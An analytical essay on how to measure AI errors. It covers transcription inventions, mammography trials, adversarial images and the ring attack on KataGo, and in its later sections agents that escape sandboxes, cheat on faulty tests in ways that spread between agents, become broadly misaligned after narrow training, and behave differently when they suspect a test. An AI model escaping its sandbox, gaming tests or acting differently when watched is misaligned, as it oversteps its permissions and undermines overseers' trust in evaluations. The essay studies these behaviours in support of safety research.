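But better plans don't necessarily make patients healthier. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The trial may have missed a small benefit, and some patients recover regardless of their plan. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a higher score as proof that fewer people were harmed.

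### Sentences nobody said

Many clinics now use AI to write up consultations. Typically, one program transcribes the conversation and another turns the transcript into a clinical note. The transcription program can insert a sentence that nobody said, which is one of the most clearly alien errors in medicine.

In one example from *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), a woman described her mother's death in an interview, and OpenAI's Whisper added the words "My wife, whom I loved so much" to the transcript. A human typist might mishear a word but would be unlikely to invent a phrase like this. Whisper's transcripts of four of the 16 full conversations in that test contained invented text.

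The best-known study of the problem is also from 2024. As Zolkepli recounts, it used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection used to study the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of those inventions, 38%, or about 50, were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority.

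Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People with aphasia often pause to search for a word, and may find it harder to correct their records. This is another reason to report error rates separately for each group of patients.

The problem goes beyond Whisper. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech-recognition models that were among the best in mid-2025 on recordings of companies' earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult clips on which the models disagreed. Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, did not reliably show which transcripts contained invented text, and some that did had an error rate of only about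 6%.

On average, ten phrases made up 55% of a model's inventions, and all seven models invented "thank you" and "okay". These are mostly harmless. But a language model that graded the inventions rated more than a quarter as severely distorting the meaning, even for the models that mainly added harmless words.

Clinics don't know whether a second model would catch these errors. The models often invent the same phrases, but they may do so on different recordings. Barański and colleagues' data can't settle this, because the team chose clips on which the models disagreed, which would tend to exclude clips on which they all made the same mistake. Zolkepli warns that the flaw can spread, since developers train other models on Whisper's transcripts. But it may weaken as it spreads. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that one such model, Distil-Whisper, invents less than Whisper does on long recordings.

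According to *Calm-Whisper*, reviewers can recognise and remove most invented text. Automatic detection is harder. For every 100 transcripts with inventions, the best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper would catch about 58, and would also flag about 50 transcripts without any. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) proposes a simpler method, which is to find and delete phrases on a list of the most common inventions. That should work for stray subtitle credits, but it could also delete a patient's real "thank you", and it would miss less common inventions such as the beloved wife.

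Inventions are even harder to catch once they reach the clinical note. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes rules for checking AI-written notes against transcripts. A note fails if it includes a drug, dose or test that the transcript doesn't mention, but it can include conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The rules are sensibly strictest about the most dangerous errors. But if the transcription program fills a pause with "I stopped taking my blood thinner", a note that records this will pass because it matches the transcript.

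The doctor who was in the room may notice that the AI invented a sentence in the note, but a colleague who reads it a year later cannot. Evaluators should therefore check notes against the original audio. They should give a lot of weight to an invented sentence about a blood thinner, because it is dangerous and easy to miss, and almost none to an invented "thank you", even though both errors are equally alien.

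### Breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening allows a more direct test of harm, because many of the cancers it misses cause symptoms before the next appointment. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

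If a tenth of mammograms score 10, every 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

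| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

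Lund University also reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, but this may overstate the benefit. The figures in the table imply about 338 detected cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the two groups presumably had similar numbers of cancers at the start, most of the extra ones detected would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding a slow-growing cancer early can save a life, but some would never have caused trouble, and treating those does only harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, so interval cancers are a better guide to what screening missed.

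Gommers and colleagues' results don't depend on whether the AI and the radiologists missed the same cancers. Suppose the AI gives a score of 2 to a mammogram with a tumour that any radiologist would see. That is an alien error, but a radiologist still reads the image and will probably catch it. A tired radiologist might also overlook a small tumour until the AI marks it. A cancer goes undetected only if it gets past the whole screening process, and the trial counts it the same way regardless of how strange the mistakes were. In effect, the trial measured part of the uncaught harm directly, without needing estimates of catch rates.

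An evaluator who compared the AI with radiologists image by image might have found many alien misses and rejected it. Radiologists would then have had to do nearly twice as much reading, with no evidence that fewer cancers would have been missed.

The results apply only to the process the researchers tested, in which at least one radiologist read every image. If a clinic let the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself, nobody would catch the obvious tumour with a score of 2. The clinic would need a new trial, even if the software hadn't changed.

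Very rare faults are also hard to detect in a trial of this size. A fault that made the whole screening process miss a cancer in one woman in 50,000 would have caused about one interval cancer in the AI group, and nobody would have spotted it among the other 81. If a software update later made the fault common, every clinic using the software could start missing the same kind of cancer, and the interval cancers might take up to two years to reveal the problem. Clinics could find out much sooner by running each update on a large set of old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known.

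## What do adversarial examples show about rare, extreme errors?

A fault that affects one patient in 50,000 hardly changes a model's average performance, and a hospital may be able to tolerate it. The fault is harder to tolerate if someone can trigger it on purpose. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, usually by a change that people would ignore.

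The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a slight change to its pixels. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the change is too small for a standard image file to store.

### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

A classifier receives a small colour photograph as a list of about 150,000 numbers. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "gibbon". Suppose every weight is either $w$ or $-w$, and someone changes each of the $n$ numbers by a tiny amount, $\epsilon$. If each change is randomly up or down, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon w$. If every change is chosen to raise the score, the score rises by $n\epsilon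 w$. With 150,000 numbers, the second shift is almost 390 times as large as the first, although the two altered photographs look equally normal.

Real networks are more complicated than this, but many behave roughly like a simple sum when the changes are small enough. Random noise is therefore a poor test of what a deliberately chosen change would do to a classifier. For example, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten networks and then tried them on two others, which gave the intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time. When the researchers turned the same alterations upside down before adding them, the two networks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

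### Photographs that nobody has altered

ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary, unaltered photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them. Its compilers called these "natural adversarial examples", but Wichmann and Geirhos object to the name. They say these are just hard images, which any visual system sometimes gets wrong, whereas an attacker can make a network misclassify almost any picture.

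A score on ImageNet-A measures how well a classifier handles hard photographs, but not how often they occur in use, because the compilers chose them for being hard. If one photograph in a thousand is that hard and a classifier fails on 90% of them, those failures add only 0.09 percentage points to its error rate. An ordinary average can account for such errors if hard photographs are about as common in the test as in real use.

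That condition is difficult to meet. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study of eight networks that classified 70–80% of standard photographs correctly. When objects were shown from slightly unusual angles, most of the networks scored below 20%, and the best scored below 50%. The researchers had searched for angles that were difficult for the networks, but the networks also misclassified real photographs taken from similar angles. People have no trouble with the published examples. A delivery robot would encounter objects at unusual angles even if no one had arranged them that way.

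Even a careful copy of a test can give a different score. When another team rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure, the networks' accuracy fell by 10–12%. All these networks are old, and newer ones handle unusual pictures better, but average accuracy still describes performance only on the mix of inputs tested.

### One in a million, every time

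Suppose a bank uses a program to read the amounts on cheques, and an odd pen stroke that appears on one honest cheque in a million makes the program add a zero. If the bank handles a million honest cheques a day, it will misread about one of them. A fraudster who discovers the pen stroke can use it on every cheque.

If $e$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs, $a$ is the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $w$ is how often their attacks work, the overall error rate is

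$$(1-a)\,e + a\,w$$

If $e$ is one in a million and a trick always works, fraudsters who write only one cheque in 10,000 raise the error rate about a hundredfold. The bank's test was accurate for honest customers, but it couldn't measure $w$ because nobody in the test was trying to make the program fail.

The gap between random and deliberate damage varies a lot. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a fairly small gap in Leduc, a simplified form of poker. The experimenters prevented a program from making some of its usual moves in about 65 of the situations it could face. Its average score was −1.03 when they chose the situations at random and −2.32 when a trained adversary chose them. A test with random removals would have shown less than half of the loss the adversary caused, but it would still have given some warning.

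Wichmann and Geirhos imagine an extreme case, a test made up of adversarial images and odd viewpoints that could reduce a network's accuracy to 0% while hardly affecting people's. Someone could also collect distorted pictures on which people do badly and networks do very well. The claim that a network is "more accurate than people" is therefore incomplete without an account of who chose the inputs.

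### Beating KataGo with bad Go

The board game Go has provided some of the clearest evidence on how large $w$ can be in a very capable system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo evaluates for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

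Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the copy's network evaluation of any position but not to the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. After they added a rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second one, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move and playing without the new rule.

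Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A human overseer who stepped in only when that estimate fell would usually be too late.

More search lowers the adversary's win rate, but only slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues compare this kind of search to methods that let language models consider alternatives and reflect on their answers. If the comparison holds, giving a reasoning model more computing time will make attacks harder but not impossible.

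One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. Most people in the field had expected him to lose. He presumably faced a much newer version, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they give some idea of how much it helps to know a weakness.

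Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Years of ordinary use therefore revealed very little about what an opponent could do. Training the second adversary took about 2,223 days of processor time. At a dollar an hour, that would cost around $53,000, which is a lot to spend on winning a board game but not on defrauding a bank. Only the first attacker has to pay this, because others can copy the strategy for free.

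Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people using the ring strategy have beaten both, along with several other top programs. Comparing these programs' results with one another would not have exposed a weakness they all had.

### Why the defences failed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of protecting Go programs. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The second was to train the program to resist the latest adversary, then train the adversary to beat it again, for nine rounds. The third was to build a new program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's convolutional network focused on small areas, which might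 have made it misjudge large shapes.

| Defence | Result against the original adversary | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | Never lost | Lost 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely lost | Lost 90% of games |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% of games | Lost 78% of games |

The programs used different amounts of search, so these figures don't show which defence was best. They do show that success against an old attack is weak evidence of success against the next one. Most of the new attacks still used rings, but of a different size or with different stones inside. People handle these variations about equally easily, but the programs had to learn each one more or less separately. One adversary won 91% of games with a new kind of attack, which got a late-2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

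The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Blocking known attacks also took fairly little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

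Later results leave this open. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 existing games by the original adversary, and an adversary trained against the new network might do much better.

KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. KataGo's website rates one of the new networks as its strongest yet, but the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. A network could keep climbing in that ranking even if it still misjudged rings of stones.

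Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but recent language models also gave worse medical advice when specialists changed irrelevant details of a case. The specialists weren't looking for the most damaging changes, so someone who was could presumably do more harm.

### Would the same tricks work on people?

The mistake with rings is clearly alien, because a novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. It is harder to say whether errors on adversarial images are alien, because some experiments suggest that people see part of what the networks detect.

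Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments in which people looked at images that had fooled a network. In the first, the images were abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had given and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When participants chose from 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance.

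Later experiments used ordinary objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network had labelled a power drill. For 78% of these objects, people chose the network's label more often than chance. But they were choosing between that label and a random one, and didn't have to believe that an orange was a drill. Zhou and Firestone themselves note that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while these networks had to pick a label for everything.

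These results are better evidence of whether people can anticipate an error than of whether they would make it. An overseer who suspected tampering might be able to guess the network's label. Suspecting tampering wouldn't help with the panda image, in which Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon. They add that people may miss such tiny changes because of the limits of their eyes and screens. If so, the image reveals little about how people recognise objects.

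Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images could make people give wrong answers. They showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds each and asked, for instance, whether each one was a cat or a dog. They had altered some pictures to fool neural networks adapted to blur images roughly as the eye does. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the alterations weren't just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also flipped the alterations upside down before adding them to pictures. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse when the alterations were the right way up.

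In another part of the experiment, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant might have to label a picture "cat" or "dog" when it showed an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to resemble a dog. People chose the intended animal more often than chance. The effect seems to depend on time pressure, because people with unlimited time could generally still tell what the altered pictures showed.

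Wichmann and Geirhos deny that this experiment shows a human version of the problem. It used pairs that are easy to confuse, such as spiders and snakes, and showed the pictures so briefly that people were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered ones. The changes were also large enough to see, at up to about 16% of the brightness range. A change of at most 1% per pixel made a common network label a bunch of bananas as a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change that small could cause such an error in a person, and they describe an experiment that could refute this.

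They are probably right about bananas, but people might have blind spots comparable to KataGo's that nobody has had the chance to find. Wang and colleagues searched KataGo for weaknesses by training an adversary against a fixed copy, which did not tire or learn between games. Nobody can search a brain that way, so the lack of human examples is weaker evidence than it seems.

People have other kinds of weaknesses, such as falling for phishing emails. A fair comparison would therefore compare how AI systems and people perform under attack. If con artists fool a bank's clerks 5% of the time and its program 2% of the time, the program is better at stopping fraud, however odd its mistakes look. The bank would have to keep checking, though, because a trick that fools one copy of the program will usually fool them all, while clerks differ and can warn each other.

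### Which systems need a worst-case score?

The worst case is usually impossible to calculate. Go, for example, has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. Evaluators can instead report how often attacks succeed for a given amount of effort, such as 97% for an attacker with 14% of KataGo's training computation. If they find no successful attack, they should say how hard they looked. Attackers should also be free to adapt to the final version of the system, since all three defended Go programs would have looked safe if tested only against the old attack.

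Some systems don't need adversarial testing. An average error rate is good enough when the people who supply the inputs have nothing to gain from an error and the test resembles normal use. Reading mammograms and identifying dog breeds mostly fit that description. A hospital that buys a new scanner should test the software again, but it doesn't need to hire someone to try to fool it.

At the other extreme, spam filters, fraud detection and identity checks face opponents who choose the inputs, profit from errors, and can often try again after a failure. A bank that tests its fraud detector on last year's fraud will learn only how well the detector stops people who haven't changed their methods.

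Inputs can also become adversarial without any malice. Suppose a chemist uses a model to score a million molecules, of which ten would make good drugs. The model gives all ten a top score, but it gives the same score to one in every 10,000 useless molecules. About 100 of the 110 top-scoring molecules will then be useless, even though the model's error rate is only 0.01%. Job applicants who reword their CVs until they pass a screening program create a similar problem. Evaluators should test such systems on the inputs they select, because the errors are concentrated there.

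Self-driving cars fall in between. Most of what they encounter on the road isn't designed to fool them, so crash rates are informative. Someone could alter a speed-limit sign so that a car misreads it, but human drivers are also vulnerable to sabotage, such as the theft of a stop sign. A special test is most useful for attacks that are easy to carry out, work on a whole fleet and wouldn't fool a person.

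An attacker gains as much from a humanlike error as from an alien one. The difference can matter a great deal to a defender who has a person check the program's decisions, because the attacker then needs an input that fools both. An amateur with the authority to overrule KataGo about rings could have stopped the adversary that beat it. But the amateur would have had to be willing to contradict a much stronger player that put its chance of winning at 99%, and the next adversary could be trained against the two of them together.

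## What does this mean for safety tests of language models and agents?

An AI agent can do harm while carrying out an ordinary task for a well-meaning user, even when no one is attacking it. Developers test for this before they release a model. They write scenarios, run the model in each one, have a person or another model judge each run for rule violations, and report the share of scenarios with a violation.

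Anthropic published such a rate for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The testers used a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and deliberately made it insecure. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

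These figures probably come from Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and leaves something useful outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency, but they don't tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Siren records whether a model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without reasonable authorisation (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The 3.1% appears to be the rate for the second of these. Anthropic's newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios, but used something without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

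About two-thirds of Mythos 5's uses of outside resources lacked reasonable authorisation, compared with between a fifth and a half of Mythos 5.2's. If these figures are comparable, Mythos 5.2's remaining failures are also milder.

The rate doesn't show where the failures occur. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios across 26 kinds of flawed sandbox, or about 65 per kind. A rate of 3.1% means about 53 failures. There could be about two in each kind of sandbox, or all 53 could be in one kind, where the model would fail about 80% of the time. A company that used that kind of sandbox would have a serious problem, and companies that used only the other kinds would have none.

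Small changes to the instructions can also affect behavior more than the choice of model. The models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when the testers described it and its limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked access. Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards in its products, and warns that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use.

### Out of how many?

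A rate also depends on which cases testers include in the denominator. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from a test in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

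Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as bad. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but the first stage of the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million, and most of the rest probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system. All four incidents happened in one outside partner's tests, which a configuration error had connected to the internet. To estimate how likely a model is to do this again, we would want to know how many runs had that error.

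The count may also be too low. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. AISI treats its figures for cheating in tests as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of violations and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 3.1% means a true rate of about 3.9%. That undercount is a small problem if the monitor misses violations at random, but a large one if it always misses the worst kind.

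### Cheating that spreads

Most research on misbehaving agents has tested them one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. He preregistered the experiments, fixing the predictions and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

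Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules forbade tailoring the program to the tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or give up and report the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

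Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of all the team's previous submissions. An automatic check labelled programs "accepted" if they passed the tests, even by cheating. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A test of single agents would give little warning of this. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating unprompted. The chance that at least one does is about 69%. If one accepted cheat is enough to make 94% of the others follow, then on average about two-thirds of all agents will cheat, even though the test gave a rate of 7%.

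Seeing the cheat explains only part of the increase. The team instructions said that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated without seeing anyone else's work. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats on record. Cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one, and from 9% to 86% for another model, gpt-4.1.

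Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So susceptibility varies a lot between models. It may also vary between tasks, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These results also complicate the formula for uncaught harm, which counts an error as harmless once it is caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated, so rejecting nearly every cheat didn't stop the cheating from spreading. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test this.

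Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early enough. Vaid put one cheater into networks of 256 agents that could each see unlabelled work from six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Once the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

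How long the habit lasts is unclear. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). But in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

This effect isn't especially alien. Vaid compares it to research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. A penalty on alien errors would probably miss it, even though it can raise the failure rate from 7% to 94%. Testers would do better to run agents in the kind of team they will work in. They would still need to measure how often a first cheat occurs in practice, because Vaid planted it in most of his experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test.

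### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Misconduct can also spread from one task to another through training. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained to misbehave on a narrow task misbehaves much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

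The researchers had not expected this, and it is easy to see why. A programmer who picks up careless habits does not start to praise the enslavement of humanity. The failure is therefore clearly alien, and a test of the model's code would have found the security flaws and nothing else. (The 20% isn't a rate for ordinary conversation, because the questions were selected.)

In one of the paper's comparisons, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. This suggests that the broad misalignment came from what the original examples implied about the assistant who wrote the code, not just from the code itself.

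Later work supports this. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. The pattern grows stronger in models with emergent misalignment. On this account, the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and rewarding it for secretly sabotaging code makes it behave more like the kind of person who would do that. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely undid the change.

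*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, reports a similar result in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. These models went on to misbehave in other ways, but much less so if their instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in that setting. As with the security class, the same behaviour generalises differently depending on what it implies about the model.

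Developers can now make a rough prediction by asking what sort of character would produce a given set of training examples. They can also test a model's wider conduct after narrow training, which is more useful than marking it down for strangeness. But they had no reason to run such a test before anyone knew about the problem, which is the best argument for treating an alien error as a warning about undiscovered ones. That warning becomes much weaker once someone has a decent explanation for the error, even though the error looks just as odd.

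### The same failure every time, or a different one?

Two models with the same failure rate may need very different remedies, depending on whether they fail consistently. The split between bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues use can be written as

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They call the share of the total error that comes from variance the error's incoherence. For example, a run could score 1 if the agent breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent breaks the rule with probability $p$ in some scenario, its squared bias there is $p^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $p$.

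An agent that always breaks the rule in the same 3% of scenarios has an incoherence of 0%, while one with a 3% chance of breaking it in every scenario has an incoherence of 97%.

| | Consistent agent | Scattered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 3% | 3% |
| Failure rate if three runs vote | 3% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a failure in 20 runs of one scenario | 0% or 100% | 46% |

The priority with the consistent agent is to find the 3% of scenarios where it fails and either fix the model or keep it away from them. The scattered agent has no particular scenario to avoid. Voting across runs works well if the agent only gives advice, but it can't restore a file that one run has already deleted. For agents that act, backups and a check before any irreversible step would be more useful.

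A consistent failure is more worrying if it comes from a wrong aim, because blocking one route may just lead the agent to take another. But consistency alone doesn't prove a wrong aim. An agent might leave the sandbox every time because it misreads the same ambiguous instruction, and clearer wording would fix that. An agent with a wrong aim can also fail in different ways, such as using a stolen password in one run and switching off a log in the next. Testers should therefore vary the obstacles and see whether the agent keeps reaching the same result by different means.

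Developers have begun to report what models are trying to do when they misbehave, as well as how often they misbehave. In a September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the unwanted behaviours it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. The rate is low, but 0.01% of 100 million completions would still be 10,000. Knowing the aim is useful because an agent that breaks rules to please its user will probably stop if the user objects, while one with its own goal might hide what it is doing.

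Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became, even after controlling for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If this holds for future systems, their failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

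That is only mildly reassuring. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 6% to 1% and variance from 4% to 3%, total error falls from 10% to 4% but incoherence rises from 40% to 75%. Incoherence can also rise because variance has grown, which makes the model worse. And even if most failures are scattered, a few consistent ones can cause most of the harm.

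### Does the model know it is a test?

So far, I have assumed that models behave in tests as they do in use. This is increasingly doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, but there is some evidence that models do act on it. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A LessWrong post about these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of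 how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

Without such an estimate, a low failure rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and breaks a rule in 3.1% of all scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, its failure rate in ordinary use might also be about 3.1%. But if all the failures occurred in the 4% of scenarios where it suspected nothing, it failed in about 78% of those.

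A model that suspects it is being tested can also change the mix of errors that testers see, because it can only hold back failures that it has some control over. Suppose that in every 10,000 real tasks a model makes 50 accidental errors and knowingly breaks a rule 50 times. If it avoids 90% of the deliberate violations when it suspects a test, a test of the same size will find 50 accidents and 5 violations. The measured failure rate will be 45% lower than the real one, and the share of failures that are deliberate will be 9% instead of half. Testers would conclude that most of the model's failures are accidents, and might spend money on backups when they needed better monitoring.

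A test could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks that it would avoid in real use. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Internal activity may be a better guide. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that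 those tests already look artificial to the model.

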